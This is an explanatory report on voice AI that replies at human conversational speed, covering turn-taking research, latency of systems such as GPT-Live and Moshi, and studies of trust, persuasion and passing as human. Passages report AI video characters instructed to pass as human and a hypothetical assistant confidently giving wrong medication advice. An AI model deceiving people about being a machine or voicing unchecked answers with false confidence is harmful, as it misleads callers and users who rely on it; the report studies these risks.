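# Voice AI that answers at human speed: effects on trust, persuasion and misuse

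## How people time their turns in conversation, and how voice AI came to match them

Voice AI is software that holds spoken conversations with people, answering in synthetic speech. Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa made the idea familiar, but they mostly handled short commands that followed a wake word. Developers later connected voice systems to large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. This made open-ended spoken conversation possible, though at first there was a pause of several seconds before each reply. Since 2024 the pauses have shrunk towards the length of those between human speakers, and in 2026 systems that listen and speak at the same time reached a mass audience. Researchers and regulators now ask whether a machine with human timing wins more trust than it deserves, persuades better, fosters dependence or makes telephone fraud easier. The answers depend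 on how people time their turns in conversation and how closely the machines match them.

### The human baseline

Turn-taking is how speakers in a conversation decide who talks when, including their pauses, overlaps and interruptions. A voice system's response latency is the time between the end of the person's speech and the start of the system's spoken reply. Linguists measure the same interval between two people and call it a gap, or an overlap if the second speaker starts before the first has finished.

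Stivers and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, timed replies in ten languages, including major world languages and those of small indigenous communities. Speakers of all ten avoided talking over one another and kept silences short. The average gap in each language was within about 250 milliseconds (ms) of the overall average, which a later review, *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, gives as 208 ms. Japanese speakers were the quickest, at about 7 ms, and Danish speakers the slowest, at about 469 ms.

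The usual figure for human reply time is 200 milliseconds, but measured averages vary. Stivers and colleagues timed answers to yes/no questions, which come quickly. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) collects averages from several studies, and three of the four for English fall between 410 and 480 ms. The review *Human turn-taking development* cites a study of 24 languages with an average gap of only 59 ms. These studies suggest that people usually answer within half a second, and often within a quarter of a second.

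Even half a second is too short to think of a reply. Levinson and Torreira estimate that people take about 600 ms to start naming a picture: 175 ms to settle on the concept, 75 ms to find the word, and 350 ms to assemble its sounds. Preparing a sentence that describes a simple scene takes about 1,500 ms. Waiting for silence before reacting would also take too long. Consonants such as p and t contain silences of up to 180 ms, so a listener needs roughly 200 ms to distinguish a pause from part of a consonant. Reacting then takes at least another 200 ms, or about 350 ms if the listener has to choose between two prepared answers, for a total of about 550 ms. Yet in the corpora they reviewed, between 70 and 82% of changes of speaker happened in under 500 ms.

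Levinson and Torreira conclude that partway through a turn, listeners predict what the speaker is doing (asking, offering, complaining) and start to plan a reply. They then hold the reply back until signs appear that the turn is about to end. Some signs are grammatical, and others are in the prosody (the pitch, rhythm, stress and pace of speech). For instance, the final syllable tends to stretch, and the pitch moves in a characteristic way.

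A quiz experiment gives this account its most direct support. Bögels, Magyari and Levinson asked people questions in which the decisive clue, such as "007", came either early or late in the sentence. Meyer (2023) reports in *Timing in Conversation* that answers came about 300 ms sooner when the clue came early, and that brain recordings indicated people had started planning before the question ended. But even these answers took 650 ms on average, more than twice the usual conversational gap. Meyer also describes an experiment in which speakers could have planned their sentence well in advance but mostly waited until their partner had nearly finished. *Ultrasound measurements of interactive turn-taking in question-answer sequences* also notes that many of the quick changes of speaker in recorded conversation involve fillers, particles or brief acknowledgements, which need little planning.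 It seems well established that people predict when a turn will end, but how early they plan the content of their replies is less settled.

A backchannel is a short sound, such as "mhmm", that shows a listener is paying attention without trying to take over the conversation. Levinson and Torreira analysed 348 English telephone conversations, about 38 hours of talk, and found that both people spoke at once only 3.8% of the time. In a sample of 200 such overlaps, 73% involved a backchannel or a short word of agreement. A system that treats every sound from the user as an interruption will therefore be wrong much of the time.

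Listeners also read meaning into long gaps. Pauses of 700 ms or more tend to precede refusals and other unwelcome answers, and experiments show that listeners start to infer such an answer at about 600 ms. In one recorded call that Levinson and Torreira quote, a man asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday and, after two seconds of silence, answers himself, "Probably not." Before May 2024, ChatGPT's voice mode usually took longer than two seconds to reply.

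### Why the first systems were slow

The original ChatGPT voice mode was a cascaded system, one that chains three models: speech to text, text to text, and text to speech. A reply passes through these steps:

1. A detector monitors the incoming sound and declares the user's turn over after a set length of silence.
2. The first model completes its transcript of what the user said.
3. A language model starts to write a reply.
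4. The third model turns the opening words of that reply into sound.
5. The sound travels over the network to the user's device, as the user's own speech had to travel the other way.

The delay that the user hears is the sum of what each step adds:

*response latency = silence before the detector acts + transcription + first word of the reply + first audio + network*

The figures in this example are round numbers, not measurements of any product. Suppose the detector waits for 500 ms of silence, the transcript takes another 150 ms, the language model needs 400 ms for its first words, the speech model needs 200 ms to voice them, and the network adds 150 ms. The reply starts after 1,400 ms, seven times the commonly quoted human gap of 200 ms. This assumes that the speech model starts on the opening words while the language model writes the rest. If the speech model waits for the whole text,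 and that takes three seconds to write, the reply starts after four seconds.

Real pipelines were in that range. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) gives the old voice mode's average latency as 2.8 seconds with the GPT-3.5 language model and 5.4 seconds with the stronger GPT-4. GPT-4 also received only a transcript, so it could not detect tone of voice, background noise or the presence of several speakers, and it could not produce laughter or an emotional tone.

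Faster chips and smaller models shorten most of the delay, but not the first part, which is a deliberate wait. *People Making Conversation* (2026), a comparison of real-time speech systems, lists 500 ms of silence as the documented default for OpenAI's detector and 300 ms as the faster variant. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live also used 500 ms. At 500 ms, the detector alone takes more than twice the typical human gap before any model begins to compose a reply.

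If a developer lowers the silence threshold, the system will interrupt people who have only paused. No threshold avoids the problem, because the length of a silence is a poor guide to whether someone has finished. In one dataset that Levinson and Torreira cite, pauses within a speaker's turn were on average about 140 ms *longer* than gaps between speakers.

### Removing the chain, then the turn

A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio without converting everything to text in between. OpenAI announced the best-known early example, GPT-4o, in May 2024. Using a single model replaces the three middle terms of the sum with one. In the illustrative example, if that model takes 300 ms where the chain took 750 ms, the total falls from 1,400 to 950 ms. Because the model processes sound directly, it can also detect and produce tone of voice.

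OpenAI reported that GPT-4o could respond to audio in as little as 232 ms and in 320 ms on average, and likened this to human response time in conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), its report on pre-release safety testing, repeats both numbers. They are probably the most quoted figures in the field, but the announcement does not specify the point from which they are measured. A system that waits for 500 ms of silence before responding cannot begin speaking 320 ms after the user stops, so the figures presumably cover only the model's own response time and exclude the time the detector spends waiting for silence.

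Later measurements on a telephone fit that reading. Agora's *OpenAI Didn't Publish GPT-Live's Latency. So We Measured It* (2026) reports that Advanced Voice Mode, the turn-based ChatGPT feature that grew out of GPT-4o, typically started replying about 1.3 seconds after the user stopped talking. That was much faster than the roughly five seconds Agora measured for the old pipeline, but still much slower than 320 ms.

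The remaining constraint was the need for a fixed end to each turn. A full-duplex system doesn't need one because it can listen and speak at the same time, as people can on a telephone but not on a walkie-talkie. *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024) presented the first such language model to run in real time. The team, at the Paris research laboratory Kyutai, released the system openly.

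Moshi cuts sound into tokens, small discrete units that a language model can predict much as it predicts words. It handles two streams of tokens in parallel, one for the user's voice and one for its own. At each step it takes in the latest slice of the user's sound and generates its own next slice, which may be speech or silence. Each step lasts 80 ms, so its memory of 3,000 steps covers about four minutes. Just before each slice of its own speech, the model also generates the matching piece of text. Défossez and colleagues call this technique Inner Monologue, and it made Moshi's spoken answers markedly better. They report a latency of 160 ms, or two steps, in theory and 200 ms in practice.

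This full-duplex design removes the fixed wait, because the model can choose at every step to stay silent, or to murmur "mhmm" while the user is still talking. But it must still judge whether somebody who has stopped talking has finished or is still thinking, and so far that learned judgement faces much the same trade-off between speed and interruptions as the timer it replaced. *IndicFDB* (2026), a benchmark of voice systems in English and Indian languages, tested 35 combinations of model and language. Every combination that replied in under a second on average also spoke during at least a tenth of the user's pauses, and every one that handled more than 99% of pauses correctly took at least 1.125 seconds to reply.

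Moshi's second weakness was the quality of its answers. It uses a fairly small language model, with 7 billion parameters, and must produce sound every 80 ms, which leaves little time for reasoning. It answers 4.4% of a set of spoken reasoning questions correctly, according to the *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* maintained by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

### GPT-Live

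On 8 July 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Live, a pair of full-duplex models that replaced Advanced Voice Mode as the default in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the model chooses many times per second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt, or call on a tool. It produces backchannels such as "mhmm" and "yeah", and it can stay quiet while a user thinks. When a question needs a web search or longer reasoning, GPT-Live passes it to a stronger model (GPT-5.5 at launch), keeps talking, and adds the result to the conversation when it arrives.

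At the time of the launch, more than 150 million people a week were talking to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation. That number includes people who only dictate text, and OpenAI has not published a breakdown, so the number who hold spoken conversations with it is smaller by an unknown amount.

In *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, Uberti and Malkani (2026) describe OpenAI's system from the inside. Audio travels to and from the voice model on a separate path, so a slow search delays its own result but not the speech. The system opens a session with the stronger model as soon as the conversation begins and loads the context in advance, because the voice model can fill only so much time before a late answer becomes obvious. To reduce network delay, the team cut the exchanges needed to start a call from six round trips to one. When audio packets arrive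 late, the software stretches the sound slightly and then speeds it up to recover.

ChatGPT's on-screen transcript and parts of its safety systems still work on separate messages. A server therefore reconstructs the messages afterwards from the overlapping speech, and must determine whether a given "mm hmm" counts as one.

In September OpenAI opened the model to outside developers. They can pair its voice with GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, or with another company's model, and use the combination over ordinary phone calls (OpenAI, *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026). A caller may therefore hear OpenAI's voice giving an answer that another company's model produced.

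OpenAI published no latency figure at the launch, as the newsletter The Batch noted in *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*. Agora's engineers supplied one the next day. They played recorded speech through an artificial mouth to an iPhone, 30 times per condition, and measured the delays from sound recordings. GPT-Live typically made its first sound after about 1.1 seconds, only 205 ms sooner than Advanced Voice Mode, but its delays varied much less. One in ten Advanced Voice Mode replies took more than 2.3 seconds, while GPT-Live's slow replies came only about a tenth of a second later than its typical ones. Agora sells real-time networking and says readers should discount its emphasis accordingly. It also tested only one phone in one place.

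In the same tests, GPT-Live took about 1.4 seconds to fall silent when a user deliberately interrupted it, half a second longer than its predecessor. But background speech never stopped GPT-Live, whereas it stopped the original pipeline in all 30 trials and Advanced Voice Mode in 20. GPT-Live also made a new kind of error. In a noisy room, it answered people who were not talking to it in 4 of 30 ten-second windows.

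All these timings measure the delay before the first sound, which may be only a filler such as "let me check that". *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) measured the time to a reply with actual content. A program played recorded lines from a haulier bargaining over freight rates, in 77 calls to each of three systems. GPT-Live's median was 2.4 seconds. Two modern cascaded systems took 2.6 and 3.1 seconds, and the difference between GPT-Live and the faster one was small enough to be due to chance. GPT-Live was clearly more accurate, mishearing about 3% of spoken amounts, against about 13% for the cascaded systems. Full-duplex systems therefore seem quick in good part because they fill the time before a substantive reply. People do this too, with "well" and "um", so the systems do resemble human speakers, though more in how they fill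 the delay than in how quickly they work out what to say.

### Comparable systems

Several other developers now offer voice systems that reply at least as fast as GPT-Live. The table gives Artificial Analysis' results as of early December 2026. Turn handling covers pauses, interruptions and backchannels. Reasoning is the share of spoken reasoning questions answered correctly. For GPT-Live-1, the name in brackets is the model that does the background work.

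| System | Developer | Time to first audio | Turn handling | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Live (High) | Google | 0.39 s | 94.5% | 98.3% |
| Eleven Realtime v1 Max | ElevenLabs | 0.57 s | 94.1% | 98.8% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | xAI | 0.81 s | 97.0% | 98.5% |
| Nova 2.0 Sonic | Amazon | 1.14 s | no result | 88.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | Google | 1.18 s | 96.1% | 91.7% |
| GPT-Live-1 (Sol) | OpenAI | 1.24 s | 97.3% | 89.0% |
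| GPT-Live-1 (Astra) | OpenAI | 1.34 s | 94.9% | 90.1% |
| Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus | Alibaba | 1.54 s | 98.4% | 99.2% |
| StepAudio 3 Realtime | StepFun | 8.83 s | 98.9% | 99.7% |

Gemini 4 Live responds in 0.39 seconds, about as quickly as English speakers do on the telephone. GPT-Live takes roughly three times as long. Speed and good turn handling don't always go together. StepAudio 3 has the best turn handling in the table but takes almost nine seconds to start, presumably because it reasons before it speaks.

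Small differences in such rankings deserve little weight. *IndicFDB* found GPT-Live faster than Gemini 3.8 Live wherever it could compare them, but here the order is reversed. OpenAI reports that GPT-Live-1 beats its own turn-based GPT-Realtime-2.1 by 30 percentage points on Full Duplex Bench, a standard test of turn handling. Artificial Analysis runs a subset of the same test and finds the two models within about two points of each other.

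Systems that reply at similar speeds can also have different designs. In the October comparison in *People Making Conversation*, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and Grok Voice both still relied on a detector to decide when the user had finished. Nvidia's PersonaPlex, an openly available full-duplex model that builds on Moshi, replied in 0.36 seconds in the English part of *IndicFDB* and stayed silent through 90% of pauses, but it answers only 19% of Artificial Analysis' reasoning questions. Thinking Machines Lab has paired a quick conversational model with a slower reasoning model in the background, much as OpenAI did.

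### Four changes at once

A comparison of GPT-Live with the system it replaced covers several changes at once. Response time changed by a fifth of a second in the typical case and by much more in the worst cases. The handling of interruptions mostly improved. OpenAI also reworked all nine voices, and a model that generates sound directly can be expressive in ways that the old pipeline could not. The content of the answers is much better too. The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time* gives OpenAI's scores, which rose from 45.3% to 84.2% on a test of graduate-level science questions and from 0.7% to 75.2% on finding obscure facts on the web.

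OpenAI also reports that people preferred GPT-Live-1 to Advanced Voice Mode 75.7% of the time in matched conversations of five to ten minutes. The two systems differ in many ways, so this figure doesn't measure how much of the preference was due to speed.

Comparisons between companies have the same difficulty. Artificial Analysis (2026) observed in August that users in its live tests generally preferred systems with shorter delays, and suggested that responsiveness was part of the reason. The pattern looks weaker in the December leaderboard. Gemini 4 Live replies in 0.39 seconds and has a preference rating of 949, while the older Gemini 3.1 Flash Live takes 0.96 seconds and rates 1,078. When the older model is set to reason for longer, its delay triples to 2.99 seconds, but its preference rating falls only to 1,063 and its reasoning score rises from 71% to 97%. The ratings cannot show whether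 users hardly minded the longer wait or whether they did mind but the better answers made up for it.

An experiment can isolate the effect of delay by keeping everything else the same. *People Making Conversation* ran one OpenAI model twice, with the detector set to wait for 300 ms of silence and then for 500 ms, so that any difference between the runs came from the wait alone. A test of whether speed by itself makes people more trusting or easier to persuade would also need to keep the voice and words the same and vary only the delay.

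## What fast replies do to trust

The worry that human-speed replies make people trust a machine too much rests on three claims: that listeners take a short gap as a sign of attention, rapport or sincerity; that this impression leads them to treat the system as a social partner; and that their trust then rises even though the answers are no more reliable. Psychologists have good evidence for the first claim, but most of it comes from people judging other people. Experiments with AI show that a delay of several seconds makes a voice system seem less engaging and less competent, but they don't prove that a half-second delay makes it seem trustworthy. The third claim is plausible but still rests mostly on argument rather than evidence.

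### What a short gap means between people

Templeton and colleagues, psychologists at Dartmouth College, published the best-known evidence in 2022. In their first study, described in Dartmouth's *When two people are on the same page in a conversation*, 66 strangers each had ten conversations about any topic they liked, each with a different partner of the same gender. The faster the replies came, the more people enjoyed the conversation and the more connected they felt. The same was true of friends. Chicago Booth's *Conversation bubbles as puzzle pieces* adds that the effect depends on the partner's speed, not one's own, because people take a quick reply as a sign of interest and attention.

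This correlation proves little by itself, since people who already like each other may reply faster. In another experiment, listeners heard the same recorded conversation with the gaps artificially shortened or lengthened. Those who heard short gaps perceived more connection between the speakers, according to *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends*. Only the timing differed, so it must have caused the difference. But the listeners judged how well two other people were getting on, not whether they trusted either of them.

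MindBlog's *How fast people respond to each other* (2022) reproduces the Dartmouth team's explanation that replies within 250 ms come too soon for conscious control, so they are an "honest signal" of how well two people click. To reply that quickly, a person must have followed the other's turn closely enough to predict its end. Speed is weak evidence of attention, however. In *High-quality listening behaviors linked to social connection between strangers*, people who showed more of the behaviours of a good listener also replied faster, but those one standard deviation above average in listening replied only about 0.14 standard deviations sooner.

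The gap before a machine's reply has technical causes. A developer who cuts the detector's wait from 500 to 300 ms makes every reply 200 ms faster without making the model any more attentive. The gap is a reliable signal between people because nobody can easily control it, but an engineer can change it in a voice product with a setting.

Ziano and Wang (2021), in *Slow lies*, studied sincerity, which is closer to trust. They ran 14 experiments with 7,565 people from the American and British public and French students, and registered their plans in advance for ten of them. Participants consistently judged slower answers to be less sincere, in settings from small talk to police interrogations. People told to ignore the pauses still tended to hear a slow answer as a lie, according to ScienceAlert's *A slower response makes you come across more insincere, psychologists say*. Other studies suggest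 that people do answer more slowly when they are lying, possibly because holding back the truth or inventing an alternative takes extra mental work.

How people interpret a pause depends on where it falls and who is talking. ScienceAlert notes that earlier research was inconsistent, and that in some studies a little hesitation made speakers seem *more* sincere. *The Power of Pausing*, which looked at everyday conversations such as customer service calls, found that when speakers paused, their partners murmured agreement more often and then judged them more favourably. Those pauses presumably came in the middle of a speaker's turn, where they give the listener room to respond, and not before an answer. Long gaps also feel awkward between strangers but not between friends.

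### What happens when a machine is slow

Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, tested delay in live conversation with voice AI. In virtual reality, 54 participants talked to nine characters, including a shop clerk, a hotel receptionist and a museum volunteer. A language model wrote each reply. The characters answered after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. During the wait they did nothing, displayed a loading icon with a sound, or struck a thoughtful pose and said something like "Hmm, let's see..." Every participant experienced all nine combinations of delay and waiting behavior, and the researchers varied which combination each character used.

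When the characters did nothing while participants waited, a delay of 6.5 seconds scored worse than 1.5 seconds on every question. Participants felt less absorbed and more awkward, formed a poorer impression, thought the character less competent and were less willing to talk to it again. At the end, 31 of the 54 participants named a 1.5-second character as their favourite, and 33 named a 6.5-second character as their least favourite. Random choices would have given about 18 in each case. The only significant difference between the 1.5-second and 4-second delays was in how quick the character seemed. The thoughtful pose and the "hmm" made slow characters seem quicker but did not significantly improve answers to the other questions.

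Maslych and colleagues suggest that delays reduce trust, but they didn't ask about trust separately. In the closest item, participants rated whether the character was "reliable, competent, and interactive", and someone might disagree with that merely because the character was slow. The replies were also much slower than a human's, because the system needed about 1.5 seconds to produce one. The experiment is therefore much more informative about the old ChatGPT voice mode, which had delays of several seconds, than about the difference between GPT-Live at 1.2 seconds and Gemini 4 Live at 0.39. People may stop caring about delay once the silence is no longer awkward.

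Experiments with text found nearly the opposite. Gnewuch and colleagues reported in 2018 that a customer-service chatbot seemed more human when it delayed its replies than when it answered instantly. Maslych and colleagues cite several studies in which users of text chatbots preferred a short delay to a long one or none, because it seemed more realistic.

Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, found a benefit from much longer waits. They gave 240 people writing tasks, such as composing a slogan or improving a letter to a friend, with help from GPT-4o in a chat window. Each answer began after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group, then appeared at the same pace for everyone. The 2-second group rated the answers less thoughtful and less useful than the other two groups did. Many participants took a delay to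 mean that the AI was deliberating, though some with long waits became frustrated or began to doubt its reliability.

These results are consistent with each other if people judge a delay by what the task seems to require. A hotel receptionist who stays silent for six seconds after a greeting seems broken, while a writing assistant that takes nine seconds over a draft seems careful. The research that Tan and colleagues review supports this reading: people tend to see a delay as failure where they expect speed, and as effort where they expect difficulty. If that holds for speech, an instant spoken answer to a hard question could make a system somewhat less credible. A full-duplex system may avoid the problem by saying "let me check that" at once and giving the substance later, so that it seems both prompt and deliberate. This possibility is worth testing in a separate experiment.

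Backchannels are the other part of human timing that machines now copy. Gedeus, Good and colleagues (2026), in *TANDE*, tested them on 36 young adults who discussed personal stresses with an animated AI character. While the person spoke, the character either only nodded or also made sounds such as "mhm". The type of backchannel made no significant difference to rapport, perceived empathy or engagement, and the researchers suggest that the content of the replies may matter more.

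This is weak evidence that backchannels do nothing. The sample was small, and the character backchannelled about eight times a minute on a partly random schedule that didn't depend on what the person was saying. Participants also had to press a button to end each turn, so the conversation hardly felt like one between people. Newer models should give a fairer test. *Controlling Backchannels in Streamable Full-duplex Models* (2026) trains a version of PersonaPlex to choose when to backchannel. Listeners rate how appropriate its timing is compared with human and random timing, but not how much they trust the speaker.

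In an older study that Gedeus and colleagues cite, a character that responded to the user's emotions with suitable words, facial expressions and head movements received higher ratings for trust and empathy than one that gave neutral backchannels. A human operator steered the task behind the scenes. The higher trust came from the character's response to what the user felt, which speed alone would not have provided.

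### Whether people can tell they are talking to a machine

People can treat a machine as a social partner even when they know it is a machine. Tan's participants knew they were using an AI and still interpreted its delays as thought. But if a system passes for human, listeners are likely to apply all their usual assumptions about what a quick reply means. Several recent studies have tested whether spoken AI can pass for human, though none isolates the effect of timing.

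Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded 28 people in short conversations with nine voice systems, including GPT-4o, and mixed these with recordings of conversations between two humans. Then 397 players of an online game listened and made 2,968 judgements about whether the second speaker was human. They judged the AI systems to be human between 7% and 31% of the time, depending on the system, and real people 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

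Li and colleagues traced the failures to flat, regular intonation, weak emotion, a lack of "um"s and breaths, and excessive praise and apology. The systems scored close to humans on logic and memory. Timing could hardly have affected the results, because the researchers had evened out the gaps between turns and removed many of the human conversations that contained interruptions. The judgements were made before September 2025, so they don't cover GPT-Live or its current rivals.

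In a live test, the AI has to respond to whatever the person says. For *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) put 200 people on video calls with AI characters that were instructed to present themselves as human, without telling the participants that they were AI. Afterwards, 80.5% of participants said they had realised within ten seconds, and only 1% said they never had. These answers may overstate how many people noticed and how quickly, because the question itself revealed that the other party was an AI.

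The characters in those calls took 3.79 seconds to reply on average, far longer than people do. Yet when participants described what had given the AI away, delay and timing made up only 6.6% of the cues, compared with 18.0% for unnatural movement and 16.1% for tone of voice. The AI opened each conversation, and its turns lasted about 17 seconds on average, so someone who made up their mind within ten seconds had probably judged it by its face and voice before it had to reply to anything. The low share for timing therefore doesn't show that people barely notice it.

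In October 2026 the San Francisco company Tavus announced Griffin, a model that generates a face and voice together and, like GPT-Live, can listen while it talks. Tavus' *Griffin* reports that after a one-minute live video call, 48% of people thought they had spoken to a real human. No earlier system had exceeded about 2%, which is close to the 1% in Barrington's study, where some of the characters came from Tavus. Zhang Mengran (2026) reports in China's *Science and Technology Daily* that the 48% was 26 people out of 54, so the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. Tavus ran the test itself, and has so far given the model only to a small group of testers because people could so easily mistake it for a human.

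Griffin differs from its predecessors in its face, movement, voice and timing, so the jump from 2% to 48% cannot be credited to any one of them. Zhang also reports that on VideoFDB, a benchmark from Nvidia, Griffin still differed from real people mainly in responding more slowly. If the same was true in the calls, nearly half of the participants accepted it as human even though it replied later than a person would. A 200 ms gap therefore does not seem necessary to pass as human, at least for one minute. Reacting during the other person's turn, with nods, murmurs and interruptions, may matter more than the length of the gap afterwards.

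Typed conversation is a useful comparison because it has no voice or spoken rhythm. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* describes live text chats in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when researchers gave it a persona. Without the persona, its success rate dropped sharply. Wording alone can therefore be enough for a machine to pass as human, though speech gives it more ways to fail. The judges only had to tell a human from a machine. Recognising a copy of a particular person's voice is a separate problem that matters more for fraud.

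### Trust and reliability

Trust is well calibrated when people rely on a system about as much as its accuracy warrants. If a faster system is also more accurate, it deserves more trust. The concern is about trust that rises because of the timing alone. A simple sum shows why this would matter:

*errors accepted = errors made × share of answers the user does not check*

Suppose a system gets 10 answers in 100 wrong, and users check 30% of its answers and catch any error in those. They accept 7 errors. If smoother conversation leads them to check only 10%, they accept 9, even though the system is no less accurate.

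The same calculation can favour the newer systems. On the graduate-level science questions mentioned earlier, Advanced Voice Mode got 54.7% wrong and GPT-Live 15.8%. Someone who never checked GPT-Live would accept about 16 wrong answers in every 100. To accept as few from Advanced Voice Mode, they would have had to check 71% of its answers. Most everyday questions are easier than these, but the example shows that trusting a newer system more is not necessarily a mistake.

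A wrong answer can be harder to catch when it is spoken. Suppose a man who takes lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, is cooking dinner and asks his voice assistant whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore back. Half a second later a warm voice replies, "Yes, that's fine, just take it with food," and asks what he is making. But ibuprofen can weaken the effect of lisinopril, and in some patients the combination can damage the kidneys. If the answer were on a screen, he could reread it, notice that it cites no source and follow a link to a pharmacist's advice. The spoken answer leaves him no text or link to check, and he is already talking about dinner.

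An unsure pharmacist would probably hesitate, and the hesitation would warn the listener. A voice model can be wrong without slowing down. In GPT-Live, a slower answer may even be more reliable, because the system passes harder questions to a stronger model and the result takes longer to arrive. An immediate answer may mean only that the voice model did not consult the stronger one.

Some evidence suggests that extra time helps people judge AI advice. Tan and colleagues review experiments in which well-designed delays made people better at telling correct advice from incorrect and less likely to over-rely on the AI. People skimmed when there was too little friction and found too much of it a burden. These experiments are the closest support for the claim about misplaced trust, but they tested deliberately added pauses, not spoken conversations in which the gap shrank from one second to a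 third of a second.

The argument should also specify which pause matters. Nobody can check a medical claim in the half second before hearing it, so the useful pause comes after the answer. Whether the listener gets that pause depends on what the system does next. A slow system that ends every reply with a new question leaves less time for doubt than a fast one that stops talking. GPT-Live can stay quiet while a user thinks, and people can interrupt it to ask for a source. ChatGPT also shows a transcript on screen, but the man at the stove is unlikely to look at it, and a caller on an ordinary phone line doesn't have one.

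For these reasons the risk of misplaced trust seems real, but response latency is probably a modest part of it. If every reply took a second longer, spoken answers would still leave no lasting text, sound confident and constantly invite people to keep talking. The studies of delay described here relied mainly on people's impressions of the system, and people can like a fast assistant without believing what it says. An experiment could test the effect of delay on belief by planting errors in spoken answers, varying only the delay, and counting how many errors people accept.

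### People who cannot easily read or type

Any proposal to slow these systems down has to consider the people who benefit from them most. People with poor sight, a hand tremor, dyslexia or little schooling may find it much easier to speak to a computer than to type. If they couldn't get an unchecked spoken answer, they would often go without an answer rather than carefully read a web page. Speech is usable partly because turn-taking is smooth. A blind user can't see a loading icon, so a five-second delay leaves them wondering whether the system heard the question.

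This is a good argument for responsive voice systems, but a weaker one for making them as fast as possible. In the virtual reality study, reducing the delay from 4 seconds to 1.5 made the system seem faster but brought no other significant improvement. *The effects of response time on older and young adults' interaction experience* notes that older adults may favour delayed responses that suit how fast they process information, while younger adults often want instant ones.

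Speed can also make a system harder to use. People who stammer, are recovering from a stroke or are speaking a second language tend to pause more within their turns, so a detector that waits for only 300 ms of silence will often cut them off. Full-duplex models still face this conflict between replying quickly and not interrupting, as the *IndicFDB* results showed. For these users, having time to finish matters more than getting a reply half a second sooner. Letting them set how long the system waits would serve them better than a single default chosen to impress other users.

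The same people often have the fewest ways to check what they hear. A transcript doesn't help someone who cannot read it, and a link is little better, so they need checks that work by ear. The assistant could read back a dose or a sum of money before the user acts on it, name the source of a medical claim without being asked, and repeat an answer slowly on request. These checks add a few seconds, but only after the system has replied, so it can still answer promptly.

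## Experiments on persuasion by AI voices

Misplaced trust would matter most if it made people easier to persuade. A persuasive effect is the change in people's stated opinion or behaviour compared with a control group, which typically gets no message or an unrelated one. Researchers have looked for such effects in surveys, sales calls, freight dispatch and debt collection. People change their minds or act after talking to an AI voice, at least for a while. How much the voice contributes is much less clear, and no experiment has tested whether quick replies make an argument more persuasive.

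### AI voices against human ones

OpenAI ran the best-known test in 2024, while assessing GPT-4o before releasing its voice mode widely. The more than 3,800 participants all came from US states where three election forecasters agreed that the Senate race was safe for one party, presumably to avoid tipping a close election. Some participants listened to a recorded clip in a human voice or GPT-4o's, while others spoke with a person or GPT-4o. OpenAI then measured their hypothetical party preferences.

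In OpenAI's study, the AI clips shifted opinion 78% as much as the human clips, and the AI conversations 65% as much as the human conversations. When OpenAI surveyed people again a week later, the effects were close to zero, at 0.8% for AI conversations and -0.72% for AI clips, a slight shift in the opposite direction. Participants heard clips supporting the other side only after this follow-up survey, so those clips cannot explain why the effect had faded.

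To see what the 65% means, suppose a conversation with a human raises support for a party by 4 points on a 100-point scale, and a human clip raises it by 2. The AI conversation then raises support by 2.6 points and the AI clip by about 1.6. The AI persuades more in conversation than in a clip, even though it falls further short of the human in conversation. If the human conversation raised support by only 1 point, the same 65% would be an AI effect of 0.65 points. The ratio also doesn't measure how many people changed their minds. An average of 2.6 points could mean that everyone moved a little, or that 13 people in 100 moved by 20 points.

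The ratio also compares AI with people per conversation, so it doesn't reflect how many conversations each holds. In the same example, volunteers who hold 1,000 conversations gain 4,000 points in total, while an AI that holds 10,000 gains 26,000. An AI that is less persuasive than a person per conversation can therefore have more influence overall. But if the effect disappears within a week, that influence matters little unless the calls come just before the vote.

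OpenAI rated the voice mode as low risk for persuasion and text as marginally medium, using thresholds it had set in advance. These ratings don't show that speech persuades less than writing, because the two tests differed. For text, OpenAI compared GPT-4o's articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers on selected political topics. The AI was not more persuasive overall but did better in 3 of 12 comparisons. For voice, it compared the AI with human speech and measured party preference. OpenAI has since dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks in this way.

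Outside testers had worried that false claims might be more convincing if GPT-4o spoke them with emotion or emphasis. Testing this would require an experiment in which people hear the same words in a flat voice and in an emotional one, rather than a comparison between the AI and human speakers.

Debt collection is a tougher test than a survey, because people have to pay. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and human callers at a large Chinese consumer lender. Each month the lender took a random tenth of the larger debts on which borrowers had fallen behind for the second time. It gave half of these to human callers from the start and half to AI callers for the first four days of calls, after which humans took over.

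On the first day of calls, the AI collected 9 percentage points less of the overdue amount than the humans did, a third less than the human total. By the fourth day the gap had grown to 12 points. After humans took over, it shrank to 2 points by the tenth day after the due date and 0.8 points by the thirtieth, but it was still 0.7 points after a year. Borrowers who had first heard from the AI were also 2.3 percentage points more likely to miss their next monthly payment and 1.3 points more likely to miss the twelfth.

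The lender left nearly all debts of up to 300 yuan (about 42 dollars) to AI callers permanently, while humans took over larger debts within six days. Choi and colleagues compared debts just below this limit with debts just above it. The AI was about 9 points behind after a month and still about 5 points behind after a year.

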